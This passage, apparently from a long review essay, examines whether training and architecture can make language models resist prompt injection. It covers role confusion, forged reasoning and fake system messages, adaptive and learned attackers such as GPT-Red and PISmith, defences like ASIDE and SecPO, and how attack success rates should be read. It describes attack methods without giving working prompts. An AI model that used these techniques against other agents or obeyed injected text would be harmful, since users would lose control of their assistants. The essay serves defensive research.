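The paper received wide attention as evidence that training cannot work. In the MIT Technology Review article *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, Heaven (2026) reported the researchers' claim that no amount of training will fully solve the problem. Ye told the magazine there was a "real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". Willison had interpreted the paper in June as confirming that models cannot separate privileged text from untrusted text.

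The paper itself lists as an open question how model design and training could produce a clean separation between roles. Its experiments could hardly settle this, since they measured finished models and did not try to train the confusion away. The probes covered four open-weight models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 agent trials used only the smallest gpt-oss model. Showing that clean separation is impossible would need a further argument, and Pant and colleagues' provenance theorem doesn't supply it where genuine tags make the inputs differ.

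Models may learn to go by style because, in ordinary conversations, text in user tags sounds like a user and text in reasoning tags sounds like reasoning. Style and tag predict the same thing, so training gives the model little reason to rely on the tag, which an attacker can't forge. Edelman and colleagues' small network has the same problem with imitation markers. Training on examples in which style and tag conflict would give the model a reason to rely on the tag. Researchers would also have to vary the task and position, or the model could learn one of Wang and colleagues' shortcuts.

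Cui, another of the paper's authors, told Heaven that training on discovered attacks amounts to giving the model a list of things not to do, and that no such list is exhaustive. This is a fair criticism of training that teaches only the list. But training on conflicts between tag and style is meant to teach a rule that doesn't depend on the list, and the probes don't show that such training would fail.

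By June 2026, according to Ye and colleagues' write-up, closed frontier models had improved since the experiments and could mostly resist forged reasoning. The researchers think these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, but still don't perceive the roles correctly. They regard this as a safety problem in itself, because if a model no longer acts reliably on its own reasoning, people who read that reasoning learn less about why it acted. They offer little evidence for their explanation of how the closed models resist, and they could not probe those models.

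Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who works on language model security, liked the paper but told Heaven that a combination of training and monitoring "works pretty well" and that leading models are now much harder to attack with injections. Tramèr thought it was unclear whether this is enough for highly sensitive uses.

### Building the source into the model

Some researchers have changed the architecture so that a model doesn't have to work out the source from a tag at the start of a message. Zverev and colleagues evaluate such changes with a separation score from their earlier work. The test has 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data. For each pair, the tester inserts an unrelated instruction, once in the instruction and once in the data. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears in the instruction and ignores it when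 it appears in the data. The score is roughly the average of g(x) over a fixed set of phrasings, so a model that ignores the inserted instruction in both places gets no credit. The average can still be high when g(x) is near zero for some phrasings, and those are the ones an attacker looks for.

Instructional Segment Embedding, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, adds a learned vector to each token's embedding, with a different vector for each role. Zverev and colleagues compared it with a standard architecture and with their own method, ASIDE, which rotates the data embeddings. They fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks, so they could attribute the differences to the architecture.

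ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the standard architecture, with little change in usefulness. Segment embeddings didn't raise it consistently, apparently because the vector they add fades as the model processes the text. The probes for instruction and data tokens were perfectly accurate at the first layer with either method. In later layers, their accuracy fell to about the level of the standard model with segment embeddings but stayed higher with ASIDE.

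A clearer separation inside the model doesn't reliably make it ignore injected commands. Averaged over models, ASIDE reduced the success rate of direct injections by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks and three points on another, and had no effect on a fourth. On one set of indirect injections unlike those in the familiar set, it reduced the average success rate from 45% to 36%, but the rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 45% to 50%.

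Zverev and colleagues ran an experiment that is missing from the work on role probes. They took an ASIDE model and 1,000 prompts with an instruction inserted in the data, and gave the inserted tokens the embeddings for instructions instead of those for data. The model then carried out the inserted instruction almost twice as often. Nothing else in the prompt had changed, so the embeddings must have caused the difference. Even with the correct embeddings, though, the model obeyed more than half as often as it did with the wrong ones.

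These results come from fixed benchmarks, and a method that makes the source of a text visible to the model might still fail against an attacker who searches for the right wording. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) tested their method against attacks optimised using the model's gradients. The method adds a learned vector for the text's privilege level at each intermediate layer as well as at the input, so that the signal does not fade. Attack success rates were 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than with earlier methods. If an earlier method let through half the attacks, this one would let through between 5% and 31%.

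Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and let the source affect attention directly. The application labels every token as coming from the operator, the assistant, the user or an outside source. The model adds a learned vector for the label to the token's embedding, and attention between positions i and j then starts from the score

a_ij = h_i · h_j / √d + b(r_i, r_j).

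Here h_i and h_j are the hidden states, d is their length, r_i and r_j are the labels, and b is a learned number for each pair of labels. An ordinary transformer has only the first term, which depends on the hidden states. In the new design, b is strongly negative when the assistant attends to outside text and close to zero when it attends to the user. For example, b = −4 multiplies the weight on an outside token by about 0.02, before the model rescales the weights to sum to 1.

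A finite penalty can't rule out an attack, because wording that makes h_i · h_j large enough would cancel the penalty. An infinite penalty would stop the assistant from reading web pages. The method therefore depends on fine-tuning to teach the model which influence to allow. Zhang, Huang and Gu report attack success near zero on four sets of indirect injections, including sets unlike the training data, with usefulness close to that of the original model. They also report that the model withstood attacks optimised with full access to its weights. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a model can use a text's source to resist attacks with unfamiliar wording, although attackers outside the team may find a better way to search for attacks that work.

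All of these designs need the application to supply correct labels. They also work best when the model should never follow instructions in outside text, since a penalty on all outside text weakens instructions in a manager's email as well as those in a stranger's.

### A more decisive experiment

An experiment could separate the explanations by combining the strengths of these studies:

1. Choose commands that a user may properly give, and write each one in many styles. Put every version in both the user's message and a tool result, at varying positions, so that neither style nor position predicts the tag.
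2. Train a linear probe to read the tag from these texts, then test it on styles left out of its training. Unlike the probes of Ye and colleagues, this one would lose accuracy if it relied on style.
3. Take a command in a tool result and change the part of its hidden states that the probe reads to the value it would have under user tags. Leave the text alone, and measure whether the model obeys more often. Then change the part that tracks style and leave the tag's part alone.
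4. Let an attacker search for phrasings that the model obeys in tool output, and check whether the model had represented the tag correctly when each attack succeeded.

The possible results would have different implications for training:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The probe cannot read the tag in new styles | The model loses track of the source, at least in any form a linear probe can find |
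| The probe can read the tag, but changing it has no effect on obedience | The model records the source but doesn't use it |
| Changing the tag affects obedience, and attacks succeed when the tag is misrepresented | Role confusion explains the successful attacks |
| Changing the tag affects obedience, and the search finds no successful attack | The model resists by source, within that attacker's budget |

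Running the experiment before and after training would show whether training changed how the model uses the source or only which attacks it refuses. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to evaluate defences in a similar way, and Gupta and Tembey call for intervening on hidden states and testing against attackers who adapt to the detector. For closed models, only the developers can do the second and third steps, but outsiders can still estimate g(x) by putting the same command in both places and searching for phrasings that make the difference disappear.

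## Whether training against attacks protects against new ones

The strongest evidence so far that trained defences fail against new attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

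The original tests replayed fixed lists of attacks or ran a generic search with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposes candidate attacks, observes how the defended system responds, and keeps and revises the most promising ones. In one version, a language model learns to attack through reinforcement learning. In another, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts as part of an evolutionary search.

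Three of the 12 defences train the model itself. Meta-SecAlign had let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but the evolutionary search succeeded in 96% of cases. Circuit Breakers, a method of training against jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time against the learned attacker, and StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. The attackers' goals were ordinary ones from existing benchmarks, and the goal for StruQ was the one its designers had used, to make the model print a set phrase. Changing the wording of the attack was enough to defeat all three defences.

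Human attackers did even better. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that the evolutionary search also attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. This compares one program with the best of several hundred people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

The researchers deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether the defences worked at all. The results show that these systems aren't perfectly resistant and can't withstand a well-funded attacker. The study didn't measure how hard each defence is to break, so a hobbyist with only twenty attempts might have had much less success.

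Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, wrote that training has given meaningful robustness only when the developer optimises the attacks "inside the training loop", and then only against the kinds of attack used there. The evidence they cite comes from image classifiers, including the networks of Mądry and colleagues. Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences, uses a min-max objective to train a separate detector against a simulated adaptive attacker. Its designers had reported almost no missed attacks, but the learned attacker got past it every time, which suggests that a min-max objective isn't enough by itself. Presumably the simulated attacker was much weaker than the learned one.

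Whether the exception holds for language models depends partly on what counts as a new attack. The attacks used in a test can differ from those used in training in their wording, their family (such as forged reasoning), the attacker's goal, or the person or program that searches for wordings. A model may do well against one kind of new attack and badly against another.

### Self-play at OpenAI

*GPT-Red* describes the largest attempt so far to put the search inside the training. OpenAI trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, together with a group of defender models. In IH-Challenge, OpenAI's earlier method, the attacker's weights stayed fixed, but here both sides learn. Each round of this self-play runs as follows:

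1. Software picks a defender, a task for it, a harmful goal, and one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what the defender does, and revises the draft until it is ready to submit one.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't change. A rejected attack earns nothing.
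4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the goal. The defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

OpenAI started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it does for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. It calls this the largest documented safety training run.

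In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often kept reusing a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that a group of defenders, each resistant to different attacks, rewarded the attacker for probing each model's weaknesses. When the researchers took attacks found against one of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight, many failed, so the attacker had apparently learned more than one kind of attack.

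GPT-Red became a strong attacker. OpenAI tested it on rebuilt scenarios from a 2025 public contest, whose settings and goals it had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while the human contestants did so in 13%. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of classes of attack that it never tries.

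OpenAI then had the finished attacker write injections for the training of GPT-5.6. In its announcement of *GPT-Red*, it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails about a sixth as often on its hardest test of direct injections as its best model of four months earlier. Sol also fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. The second figure isn't surprising, because Sol had trained on attacks from the same source. The paper's other tests of GPT-5.6 hold more back:

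| Test | What training had left out | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks | The hardest wordings, some sets of tasks and one whole domain | From just over 50% to 89% |
| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Scenarios and goals | More than 96% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest | Human attackers, though from a fixed list | 100% |

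OpenAI picked the half of the attacks that had succeeded most often against a defender model, so that test is harder than an ordinary one. Grading errors also keep some scores below 100%. Even so, the figures show generalisation to new tasks and goals, along with many failures. Every attack came from either GPT-Red or a list written in advance, so these tests can't show how GPT-5.6 would cope with a strong attacker that someone else had trained.

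### Whether resistance to forged reasoning spread

OpenAI's attacker also found forged reasoning, independently of Ye and colleagues. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the forgeries, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had been trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on self-play attacks.

The improvement is large, but the test attacks were new only in their wording. They came from an attacker that OpenAI had trained to specialise in strong forged reasoning, and GPT-Red, which supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks, also uses forged reasoning. To find out whether resistance spreads from one family of attack to another, OpenAI would have to remove all forged reasoning from the training and then test the model on it, but the paper reports no such experiment.

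In the self-play runs, the attacker used fake system messages early and forged reasoning only later. Its success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and it then switched to another. This order suggests that a defender that had learned to resist fake system messages could still fall for forged reasoning when first exposed to it, although both attacks imitate a trusted role. If the defender had learned the general rule that imitating a trusted role carries no authority, forged reasoning should have helped the attacker little. A larger or longer-trained defender might learn that rule.

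### A smaller version outside the laboratories

*SecPO* tests the same idea with far less computing power. Two of its researchers, Chen and Wagner, had worked on SecAlign, and a third, Sitawarin, helped break SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign, in 2025. The team identifies two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign, its loss function and the simple attacks used to train it, and replaces both.

SecAlign's loss measures a model's progress against a frozen copy that reads the attacked input. But the frozen copy tends to obey the attacker on that input, so the model can score well by being only somewhat better. In the new loss, the frozen copy reads the clean input instead:

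−log σ( β log [π(y₊|attacked) / π₀(y₊|clean)] − β log [π(y₋|attacked) / π₀(y₋|clean)] ).

As before, π is the model in training, π₀ is its frozen copy, y₊ is the answer to the user's task and y₋ is the answer to the injected task.

Suppose the frozen copy makes y₊ e⁸⁰ times as likely as y₋ on the clean input, but makes y₋ e²⁰ times as likely as y₊ on the attacked input. Training has so far made y₊ e³⁰ times as likely as y₋ on the attacked input. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ in SecAlign's loss is 0.1 × (30 − (−20)) = 5, so the loss is 0.007 and the example has almost stopped affecting the model. In the new loss, the expression is 0.1 × (30 − 80) = −5, so the loss is about 5 and the example still affects the model almost as strongly as it can. Both losses push the model in the same direction on any one example, but the new one puts more weight on examples where the injection changed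 the original model's behaviour most.

The other change is to search for effective injections during training. For each example, one language model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores how closely each response follows the injection. The highest-scoring injection becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, the model trains on the highest-scoring of the 240 injections. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 18 hours on 16 powerful graphics processors.

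The researchers tested the result with three attackers not used in the training. The first two were the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues and TAP, a tree search that prunes branches. Both had 800 attempts per task. The third came from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack. The researchers trained a new PISmith attacker against each defended model and gave it ten attempts per task.

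| Model and attacker | Meta-SecAlign | With searched attacks | With searched attacks and the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evolutionary search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, evolutionary search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

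The evolutionary search had 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. It broke the new version of Qwen3.6-27B in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% for the undefended model. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

These tests differ a good deal from the training. The training used everyday instructions, while AgentDojo requires a model to use tools over many steps. The training was also entirely in text, but the model resisted every injection written into an image, even when an adaptive attacker had 1,600 attempts. Meta-SecAlign failed on 77% to 100% of the same goals. The attackers are less new, because the evolutionary search and TAP both have a language model rewrite earlier attempts, as the search used in training does. Of the three test attackers, only PISmith learns in a different way.

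The Qwen result also complicates the exception that Nasr and colleagues made. The researchers trained Qwen on a fixed set of attacks that the search had found against Llama, and never ran a search against Qwen itself during training. With the old loss, Qwen was still quite vulnerable to the two search programs, but with the new loss it did about as well as Llama. So a fixed list can be useful, at least if a strong search produced it and the loss makes good use of it.

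The researchers examined 147 attacks that still worked after the training and found that many present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. These attacks survived the training better than blunt commands did. In more than half of the successful attacks on one benchmark, the model also finished the user's task. The researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning and told the model which text to distrust, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models or to cases where authority depends on context.

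*LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) changes the attacker's goal in the training examples instead of running a compute-heavy search for attack wordings. If the right answer is "true", SecAlign might train the model to reject an injected command whose answer is "98". LocalAlign uses an injected command whose answer is "false", which is wrong but much closer to the right answer. It gives more weight to the closest examples, so the model has to learn a finer distinction.

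Gong and colleagues tested this on datasets and attacker goals left out of the training. On questions about scientific papers, simple attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.0% against their model. For adapted versions of the attacks, the rates were 56.0% and 9.0%. This is good evidence of generalisation to new goals, but the attackers were weaker than those in SecPO's tests. They used handwritten patterns and gradient-based search, a method Nasr and colleagues found unreliable on language models.

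### Learned attackers that break frontier models

In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), Yin, Jin and colleagues showed that a failed attack can make a model look more secure than it is. They trained an attacker, PISmith, directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and it succeeded in 0% of cases. When they changed only the order of training, the same kind of attacker succeeded against both models.

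PISmith learns by comparing several attacks on the same task. If all of them fail, they earn the same reward and the attacker learns nothing. Let s be the chance that a single attack works and K the number of attacks in a group. The chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

When K is 15, the attacker learns something from about 79% of groups if s is 0.1, but from only about 0.15% if s is 0.0001. A model that resists nearly all of a beginner's attacks can therefore keep the beginner from improving, even if it can't resist an expert.

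Yin and colleagues addressed this by training the attacker first against an easier model, GPT-5-nano, then against Luna, and finally against Terra. At each step, the attacker succeeded often enough to keep learning. They trained it on software tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated agent work, and tested it on all 560 of the benchmark's attack cases, which also cover shopping and daily life.

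| Model under attack | Did the attacker train against it? | Cases broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Yes | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Yes | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | No | 47.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | No | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | No | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | No | 87.1% |

The attacker model has only four billion parameters and had broken none of these models before training. After training, it also succeeded in 29.9% of cases against Terra on AgentDojo, a benchmark it had never trained on. Its skill therefore generalised to new tasks and new targets, as a defender's resistance can.

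The best figures in OpenAI's announcement are for the Sol version of GPT-5.6, so they may not apply to Luna or Terra. But the comparison suggests that a developer's own attacker is a poor final test, because it may miss the same kinds of attack that the training data misses, and an outsider's attacker may find them.

The result for SecOPD, a related defence for reasoning models from some of the same researchers, bears more directly on SecPO. According to *SecPO*, a PISmith attacker trained in the usual way broke the SecOPD model in 9.0% of cases, while Yin and colleagues' attacker broke it in 87.1%. The two tests used different benchmarks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the difference between the attackers. Still, SecPO's 1.8% also comes from an attacker trained in the usual way, and some of that low rate may reflect the attacker's failure to learn how to attack. This doubt doesn't apply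 to the 12% and 13% in the table, because the search programs can attack without learning anything first.

A language model can also be a strong adaptive attacker without being trained for it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 16 copies of a model search for attacks together, in eight teams that shared notes and their best attempts. Their targets included four Gemini models with all outside filters switched off. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to get the assistant to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging a blood pressure reading while it books a tutoring session.

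They chose harmless goals to separate the ability to recognise danger from the ability to recognise who is giving an order. A model might refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises the danger, even if it has misjudged who is giving the order. To refuse a harmless call, it has to notice that the user never asked for it. The table gives the share of scenarios broken within 150 attempts.

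| Defender | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

When Argon attacked itself with the full allowance of 320 attempts, it succeeded in 34% of scenarios. If Google had used only its earlier models to attack Argon, it would have found no failures in this test. Recent Gemini models also fail on less than 1% of the human attacks collected in a public contest, but neither result shows that a model would resist a stronger attacker.

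Kurakin and colleagues conclude that more capable models will also write more capable attacks. Their table also shows, though they don't discuss it, that defence has on the whole improved faster than attack in this small series of models. When each model attacks itself, the success rate is 83% for 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. Argon isn't a Flash model, and the researchers don't say how Google trained each model, so the results don't show whether training against attacks caused the trend.

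It is also unclear how much the harmless goals contributed, because the researchers didn't run the same attacker with harmful goals in the same scenarios. That comparison would have shown how much of a model's resistance depends on recognising danger.

### When the training attacks repeat one another

Training rewards a learned attacker for success, so once one trick works, there is little pressure to find another. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured this effect in three training runs. The average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same purpose fell to 60–64% of its starting level, while the attacks kept succeeding.

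*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes a small experiment that added attacks from RL-Hammer, an earlier learned attacker, to a standard set of fixed attacks. The added attacks clustered around two templates. A small Qwen model trained on the larger set resisted more attacks of the kinds it had seen, but it was not measurably better at resisting whole strategies left out of the training.

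Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a larger study by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had been trained on.

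The copy trained on more attacks did worse. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked it in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the study's four setups. The researchers attribute the pattern partly to repetition. Both attackers have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers report that their attacker satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

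The finding doesn't show that training made a model worse than no training at all, because it compares two trained models. The percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally vulnerable. The researchers also chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The two collections differ in who produced the attacks as well as in size. A cleaner experiment would use collections of equal size from one attacker and vary only the number of techniques they contain.

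The explanation fits what happened at OpenAI when GPT-Red faced a single defender, and what happened with the two templates in the smaller Qwen experiment. It would also explain how a model can generalise well to new wordings but poorly to new techniques, since training on a thousand rewordings of one trick shows it many wordings but only one technique.

The same team then built PIPETTE, which groups successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker more for a new technique. It also trains the defended model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers that kept revising their attacks for about 250 attempts exploited at most 10% of the 40 weak spots on the three models tested. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before the training. Because PIPETTE changes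 both the attacks and how the model learns to respond to them, the result doesn't show how much the variety of attacks alone contributed.

A developer who wants varied attacks needs a way to measure variety. *AutoPI* (2026) guides its attacker with a list of known techniques and counts how many of them succeed. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, its attacks covered five of six broad classes, while three other adaptive attackers covered four, two and one. Its attacks were the most varied even where another attacker broke more tasks, so a high success rate is a poor guide to variety. But a list can only include techniques that someone has already described. Forged reasoning would not have been on it before researchers discovered the technique, which OpenAI found through an open-ended search.

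## Whether a low failure rate is enough against an attacker who keeps trying

A model trained on varied attacks may fail only once in a thousand attempts, but an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed. The attacker can then reuse the phrasing that worked, so the average failure rate on a test set may understate the danger.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes k of them succeeds at least once with probability

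1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at a p of 1% will succeed at least once 63% of the time. At a p of 0.05%, 1,000 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. The attacker reaches a 50% chance after roughly 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 attempts at 1% and about 1,400 at 0.05%. Making a model twenty times as reliable therefore means the attacker needs twenty times as many attempts, and how much that helps depends on how much time and money each attempt takes.

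### When repetition gains little

Attempts on the same task are often not independent. Suppose the model fails on every attempt at 1% of tasks and never fails on the rest. A tester will measure an average failure rate of 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen task will have only a 1% chance of succeeding, because repeating the attempt never changes the result.

Real tasks probably lie between these extremes. If each attempt on task i succeeds with a fixed probability pᵢ, the success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks. This rate can't exceed what the simple formula gives for the average pᵢ, because many later successes are on tasks the attacker has already broken.

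Results for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model, show the difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks got past the model's safeguards in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last two columns are calculated from the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent | If 37% of tasks never failed |
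|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The last column assumes that the other 63% of tasks fail on about 7.5% of attempts. This assumption fits the measurements well, but others might too. The measurements can't show whether the tasks that survived 100 attempts would also survive 1,000.

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 flattens in the same way. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) reports that a single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 99.9% within 36 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

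This flattening protects a particular victim whose task is hard, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who sends one email to each of a million assistants and doesn't care which of them fail. The expected number of successes is a million times p, however the failures are distributed, so a 1% failure rate gives 10,000. The Decoder makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol, against which about 3.8% of stronger injections succeed.

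### When later attempts work better

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the simple formula predicts. Jain, Hartmann and Li presented *Adaptive Adversaries* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. This benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an attacking language model reads the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds, so it can't detect repeated attempts. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the first round counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds.

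Much of that increase could come from repetition alone, since a constant success rate of 0.6% to 1.4% per round would produce the same totals. To measure the effect of learning, researchers would need to compare this attacker with one that makes 15 attempts without seeing the responses.

Results from Kurakin and colleagues are better evidence that the attacker learns from earlier attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it broke 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. If every attempt on a given scenario had the same chance of success, the second figure would be at most about 28%. The later attempts seem to have been more effective, although with only 100 scenarios, some of the gap may be due to chance.

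The averages in the ICML benchmark also hide large differences between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. That scenario accounts for about a third of Opus 4.6's failures. An attacker who knows which tasks a model handles badly can concentrate on them. Jain and colleagues also found that three attacker models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct working attacks as the best of them found alone, so a test with a single attacker model can miss more than half of them.

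### What the published rates count

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, had failure rates from 0% to 94% in OpenAI's tests. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), except for the two GPT-Red rows, which come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | What the rate counts | Failure rate |
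|---|---|---|
| Known injections in connected apps | Attacks | 0.0% |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Successes per query to the model | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | Successes per query to the model | 3.77% |
| Stronger injections in search results and function calls | Attacks | 9.0% |
| Injections collected by Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over types of harmful behaviour | 27.0% |
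| Jailbreaks on high-risk biology, designed to beat earlier GPT models | Attacks | 94.2% |

The biology jailbreaks are a different kind of attack, and OpenAI tested them without the filters that protect the public product. It also chose difficult ones, so the 94.2% is weak evidence about ordinary use. But an attacker would also choose attacks that had beaten similar models.

In the GPT-Red tests, the attacker controls only one message, and OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the model. TechRepublic cautions that the resulting rate is not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try, and what the assistant is allowed to do.

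OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better. It resisted 99.79% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones in OpenAI's own tests, again counted per query. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. It credits the indirect figure to a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. If that figure is right, GPT-6 Sol fails on indirect injections about fourteen times as often as Astra.

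Astra's two results for indirect injections also suggest that the choice of attacker matters. If at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds in 8.5% of cases, the average attempt must succeed at least 0.57% of the time (8.5%/15). That is nearly three times the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's own test. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against its automated attacker, so attacks from other sources were less similar to those in training. The tasks in the two tests also differed.

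Anthropic reports some of the lowest rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model that Anthropic has since followed with newer ones. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Against browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter, this is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios.

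In another test of Opus 4.8, on coding tasks, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Without those safeguards, one attempt by this attacker succeeded more often than 15 attempts did in the other benchmark, where the rate was 5.5%.

Two companies can also use the same term for different measurements. For its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of all attempts that succeeded. If there were 100 environments, a 1% rate could mean that one attempt worked in each environment, or that all 100 attempts worked in one environment and none worked elsewhere. For Gemini, Kurakin and colleagues report the percentage of scenarios broken within a given number of attempts. By that measure, the first result would be 100% and the second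 1%.

So these figures can't rank the companies' models. Even Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5%, both from tests that allowed 15 attempts at attacks from Gray Swan, are comparable only if the tests used the same attacks, tools and safeguards. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from contests held up to April 2026, with Astra's safeguards switched on. The figures are more useful for comparing successive models on the same test, where failure rates have mostly fallen.

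### Whether 99% is a failing grade

Willison's view that a 99% defence fails in security comes from experience with attacks such as SQL injection, which programmers can block completely and so have no reason to accept 99%. He also argued in 2022 that prompt injection needs unusually little skill, since anyone who can write a sentence in a human language is a potential attacker.

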